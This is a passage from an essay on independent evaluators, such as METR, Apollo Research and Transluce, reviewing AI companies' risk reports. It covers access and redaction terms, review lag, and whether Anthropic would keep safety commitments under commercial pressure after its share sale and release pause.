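METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports under several sets of terms. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research, and criticized the argument's rigor. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's case on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

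The terms have since improved. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

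OpenAI said in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Assessors with this much access can check the risk under present safeguards far better than outsiders can. For example, they may be able to see whether a filter is running instead of relying on a description. Time is a bigger limitation. METR's November review covered models as they stood on July 15, almost four months earlier, and Anthropic released a new model four days after the review appeared.

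External reviewers are asked very little about the company's future conduct. Under Anthropic's policy, they comment on whether a Risk Report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree, how to reduce the risks and whether the redactions are reasonable. They aren't asked how likely Anthropic is to keep its promises. About once a year, another outside body checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but this check covers only past conduct and not whether the results were safe. No one would be responsible for estimating the 30% in the invented example, which accounted for most of the risk.

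Reviewers could gather evidence about it all the same. They could count how often a company changed a rule shortly before the rule would have cost it something, and how often safety staff delayed a release against commercial pressure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors ask whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep it after a missed revenue target. The pressure has probably grown since. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on November 19. The day before, a statement that now has over 1,000 signatories had criticized its risk-taking. (The Center for AI Safety, which publishes their newsletter, led the statement.)

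Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that, eleven days after the share sale, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is some evidence that the company will give up revenue for safety, so a forecaster might lower their estimate of the chance that it drops a policy. But Anthropic was already using Model 2 internally in August with no plans to release it, so a pause in releases need not slow training or internal use. METR's staff inside the company are well placed to find out whether the pause has slowed either.
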